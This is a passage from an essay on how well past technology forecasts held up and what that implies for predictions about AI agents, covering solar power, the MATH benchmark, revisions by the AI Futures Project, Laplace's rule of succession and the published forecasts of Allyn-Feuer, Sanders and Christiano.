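Kahn and Wiener did reveal their confidence. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, notes that they agreed with 90% to 95% of the estimates behind their 100 innovations. They listed another 25 "less likely" innovations, for which they would have accepted odds as high as five to one on. This implies that they gave every innovation on the main list more than an 83% chance, but about 45% came true. Of the errors in these studies, this overconfidence is probably the most relevant to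 the people now promising agents.

The State of AI Report's predictions are precise, recent and about AI, although its authors judge the results themselves. They found that their misses were more often about timing than direction. In 2018 they predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chip companies would become an explicit part of the trade war between the United States and China within a year. That did not happen, but by 2022 chips were central to American export controls. Some of their predictions were also too cautious, such as one that investment in humanoid robots would trail off.

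### Forecasts that were too cautious

In 2009 the International Energy Agency, which advises governments on energy, projected that the world's solar power capacity would grow from 23 gigawatts to 244 by 2030. Capacity passed that level in 2016. For years afterwards, the agency's main projections showed annual installations levelling off, but installations kept rising. The agency has answered that its scenarios show the effects of existing policies and are not forecasts, but many readers used them as forecasts.

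Forecasters have made the same kind of mistake about AI. In 2021 a group of paid forecasters predicted how well language models would do on MATH, a collection of problems from school mathematics competitions. The best model at the time solved about 7% of them. The group expected about 13% by mid-2022 and 52% by mid-2025. A Google model solved 50% in June 2022, about three years earlier than forecast.

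The most extreme case is research mathematics. In "Quantifying the mathocalypse" (December 2026), the LessWrong writer djbinder counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved in the previous six months, more than in the years from 1992 to 2025 combined. A forecaster relying on those 34 years would have expected fewer than half a problem in six months, so the actual count was more than 60 times as high. The forecast would have met Kahneman's standards, with a long record and a clear definition of success, but the record came from a time when people solved the problems without much help from AI.

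Most of the causes that delayed the four late technologies were absent in these three cases. A wrong answer on MATH or a failed proof wastes only computing time, and mathematicians need only one attempt to succeed. Nobody had to buy anything, reorganise a company or get a permit. The forecasters also had little to gain from predicting an early date.

Solar power is the more instructive case because it reached wide use despite facing some of the same causes of delay. Coal and gas were good substitutes, and solar farms needed planning permission and grid connections. But one panel is useful on its own, a broken one does little harm, and factories could cut the price by making the same panel millions of times. Governments subsidized panels until they were cheap enough to compete.

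Agents that write software have much in common with the mathematics, since people can often check the result and lose little when an attempt fails. Agents that do other office work resemble solar panels in that a few are useful before everybody has them. But a buyer can check a panel's output with a meter and has no such instrument for checking whether a legal opinion is right.

These cases were chosen for their outcomes, as the late ones were, so they cannot establish how often forecasters are too cautious, but they do show that caution is not always the safer error.

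### Do the dates for AI recede?

One test doesn't require choosing a class of technologies. It compares successive forecasts of the same event and measures how far the predicted date moved for each year that passed. The speech researchers' median date slipped by 1.5 years per year between 1997 and 2009, and the car industry's dates slipped by 1 to 1.5 years per year between 2021 and 2023.

The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, has published enough revisions to allow the same test. It uses two milestones. The first is an automated coder, an AI so useful that a leading AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for programming. The second, which comes later, is a superhuman AI researcher, when the company would rather rely on AI alone than have the world's best human researchers and no AI.

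| Forecast made | Date given | Change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| April 2025 | 2027 the most likely year for the scenario; Kokotajlo's median 2028 | |
| December 2025 | Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder: late 2029 | Later |
| April 2026 | The same median: mid-2028 | More than a year earlier |
| August 2026 | Kokotajlo gives a superhuman AI researcher a 50% chance before 2029 | Slightly earlier |
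| November 2026 | All the forecasters expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 | Earlier |

A reader who took 2027 as the median forecast would see more slippage in the first row than there was. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues later added a note to *AI 2027* (2025) that 2027 had been their most likely single year and that their medians were somewhat later.

Kokotajlo's date still moved back by at least a year in the last eight months of 2025, as fast as the speech researchers' dates ever did. Applying the test at the start of 2026 would have put agents in the same group as dictation. Three months later, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reversed most of the delay, and by November the date was earlier than it had been in April 2025.

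The changes partly reflect how little anyone knows about converting measurements into dates. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) admitted that their original model relied on METR's time horizons although nobody knew what horizon an automated coder would need, or whether any finite one would be enough. They added two methods, one based on how much AI speeds up programmers and the other on AI companies' revenue. The large revision in November rested on a single METR report. Lifland and colleagues published the revision quickly and warned that their modelling might contain errors. Cotra's revision in March was also a reaction to a few striking results, and may have gone too far.

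A steadier measure is how fast events have followed the scenario, which Lifland and Kokotajlo last put at about 75% of the predicted pace. A forecaster who kept assuming full speed while progress ran at 75% would have to push the date back three months every year. That is between a sixth and a quarter of the rate at which dates for cars and speech slipped at their worst. At their earlier estimate of 65%, the scenario would move from automated coding to superintelligence between late 2027 and mid-2029.

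The history of self-driving cars shows a weakness in this test. For fifty years somebody was always predicting them in about twenty years. Around 2016 the forecasts moved much closer, just before most of them failed. An earlier date can reflect progress or excitement, and nineteen months of revisions by one small team can't separate the two as well as the speech researchers' 24 years of surveys could. The small team's forecasts are also about AI that does AI research, and no comparable series exists for agents replacing workers in general.

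### What two missed years are worth

Missed dates should lower a forecast by some amount, and a rule by the eighteenth-century mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace gives a rough idea of how much. Suppose that a technology has the same unknown chance of arriving each year, and that to begin with every value of that chance is equally plausible. After *k* years without success, the chance of success in the next year is

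1 / (*k* + 2)

The chance of failure is therefore (*k* + 1)/(*k* + 2) for the next year, (*k* + 2)/(*k* + 3) for the year after, and so on. Most terms cancel when we multiply these fractions, so the chance of still waiting after *n* more years is (*k* + 1)/(*k* + *n* + 1).

The numbers of missed years in this table are invented.

| Missed years | Chance of arrival next year | Chance within five years |
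| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 50% | 83% |
| 2 | 25% | 63% |
| 10 | 8% | 31% |
| 30 | 3% | 14% |

If the promise of an agent that works like an employee dates from January 2025, it has gone unmet for two years. By this rule it still has a good chance of coming true soon, while a promise that has gone unmet for 30 years has very little chance of doing so. After *k* unmet years, the rule implies an even chance of waiting at least *k* + 1 more, so people should expect to wait about as long again as they already have.

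The estimate depends on when we start counting. Researchers were promising thinking machines in 1956, when they first used the name "artificial intelligence". Counting from then gives 70 missed years and a 1.4% chance for next year, instead of 25%. Both start dates are defensible, so choosing between them raises Hájek's problem again.

The rule also depends only on the count. In 2016, after fifty years of forecasts, it would have given self-driving cars a 7% chance of arriving by 2020, when Waymo opened its driverless service in the Phoenix area. Someone who had looked at Waymo's cars in 2016 could have made a better forecast.

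### Adding the evidence

The other calculation starts with a probability and adjusts it for evidence. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 20% of promised technologies arrive on time, so the odds of being on time are 1 to 4. Suppose also that agents have some encouraging feature that is five times as common among on-time technologies as among late ones. Multiplying the odds by five gives 5 to 4, or a 56% chance. If the feature is only twice as common among on-time technologies, the odds become 2 to 4, or a 33% chance.

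If we start from Mullins's 37% instead of 20%, the results are 75% and 54%. So the choice of starting chance matters about as much as whether the evidence is strong or moderate.

The four technologies were chosen because they were late, so they can't be used to estimate how likely agents are to be late before considering any evidence. They can help in judging how much weight that evidence deserves. Impressive demonstrations count for almost nothing, because all four technologies had them. Steady measured improvement counts for a little more, but speech recognition had that for decades. Paying customers are better evidence still, although XCON had a very satisfied customer.

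Even a feature that none of the four late technologies had would not be overwhelming evidence that a technology will be punctual. Laplace's rule would still give an estimate that about one late technology in six has the feature. If 85% of punctual technologies have it, which is another invented figure, the feature is about five times as likely in a punctual technology as in a late one. If one of the four had the feature, the estimate for late technologies would rise to two in six, and the feature would be only about 2.5 times as likely in a punctual technology.

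It would also be a mistake to multiply the odds separately for agents' time horizons, their revenue and the earlier dates from forecasters. All three follow largely from better models, so they are closer to one piece of evidence than to three.

### Two people who used the record

Forecasters who know this history well have drawn very different conclusions from it. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) puts the chance at 0.4%, counting only AI that can do nearly all valuable work for no more than people cost and that companies have already deployed on a large scale. Allyn-Feuer worked on AI at the drug company GSK and Sanders at OpenAI. They entered the paper in an essay contest whose judges put the chance between about 10% and 45%.

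They listed ten things that would all have to happen and multiplied their probabilities, each one assuming that the earlier steps had succeeded.

| Step | Chance |
| --- | --- |
| Researchers invent the necessary algorithms | 60% |
| AI learns new tasks faster than people do | 40% |
| Running it costs less than $25 for each hour of human-equivalent work | 16% |
| Companies build good, cheap robots in large numbers | 60% |
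| Production of chips and electricity grows enormously | 46% |
| Regulation does not derail it | 70% |
| AI itself does not cause a delay | 90% |
| Wars do not derail it | 70% |
| Pandemics do not derail it | 90% |
| Severe depressions do not derail it | 95% |

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders drew on past delays in two ways. They lowered their estimate for robots partly because basic tasks remained unsolved after decades of effort, and they cited their own past forecasts as a reason to trust their judgment. In 2016, Allyn-Feuer had predicted that cars able to drive themselves within a limited area would not be on the market, or close to it, by 2021, because they would have to handle so many kinds of rare situations. He was right about the carmakers that had promised such cars, and about the reason for the delay. But Waymo was carrying the public without drivers in part of the Phoenix area by October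 2020, so on a strict reading he was too pessimistic.

They conceded that multiplying ten probabilities will almost certainly give a low answer. Their steps have an average chance of 58%, and even ten steps at 80% would give only 11%. They defended the method by arguing that the steps are general enough to cover every realistic route. They said they had also raised the later probabilities where success in the earlier steps would help.

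The defence is reasonable, but some of the estimates have held up better than others. Companies pay billions of dollars for coding agents, which would make little sense if the agents cost more than the programmers' time they save, so the 16% step looks far too low, at least for software. Even if the first three steps were certain, the overall probability would be only about 10% because of the other seven, which concern robots, factories and disasters. Much of the pessimism is therefore about things that an agent working on a computer does not need. The 0.4% may be too low even for what it describes, and it was not a forecast about office work.

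Paul Christiano drew a milder lesson from losing his bets on self-driving cars. In 2023 he wrote that people should put more trust in sceptical starting odds, but that this was "a pretty small update". Someone who gives an event even odds should not be very surprised when it doesn't happen. He also wrote that his AI predictions over the previous seven years had missed about as often in one direction as in the other.

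He put the chance of transformative AI by July 2033 at about 30%, the same figure he thought he should have given robotaxis. He defined transformative AI as systems with as much economic effect as cheap simulations of any human expert. But he saw an important difference between the cases. People who worked on self-driving cars had told him that 30% was too high, whereas the AI researchers he most respected thought it was too low. He had also spent thousands of hours thinking about AI, compared with 10 to 20 hours studying cars.

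A calculation with invented numbers supports his view that the change should be small. In it, a forecaster gives equal weight to an optimist, who gives each new technology a 60% chance of arriving by its date, and a sceptic, who gives it 10%. The forecaster's estimate is therefore 35%. When one technology misses its date, the sceptic's weight rises to 69%, because the sceptic had given a miss a 90% chance and the optimist had given it 40%. The forecaster's estimate for the next technology falls to 25%.

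Christiano's dozen or so bets should count as one miss, because they all depended on the same event. Four separate misses would lower the estimate to 12%, but only if the forecaster had picked the four technologies before knowing how they turned out.
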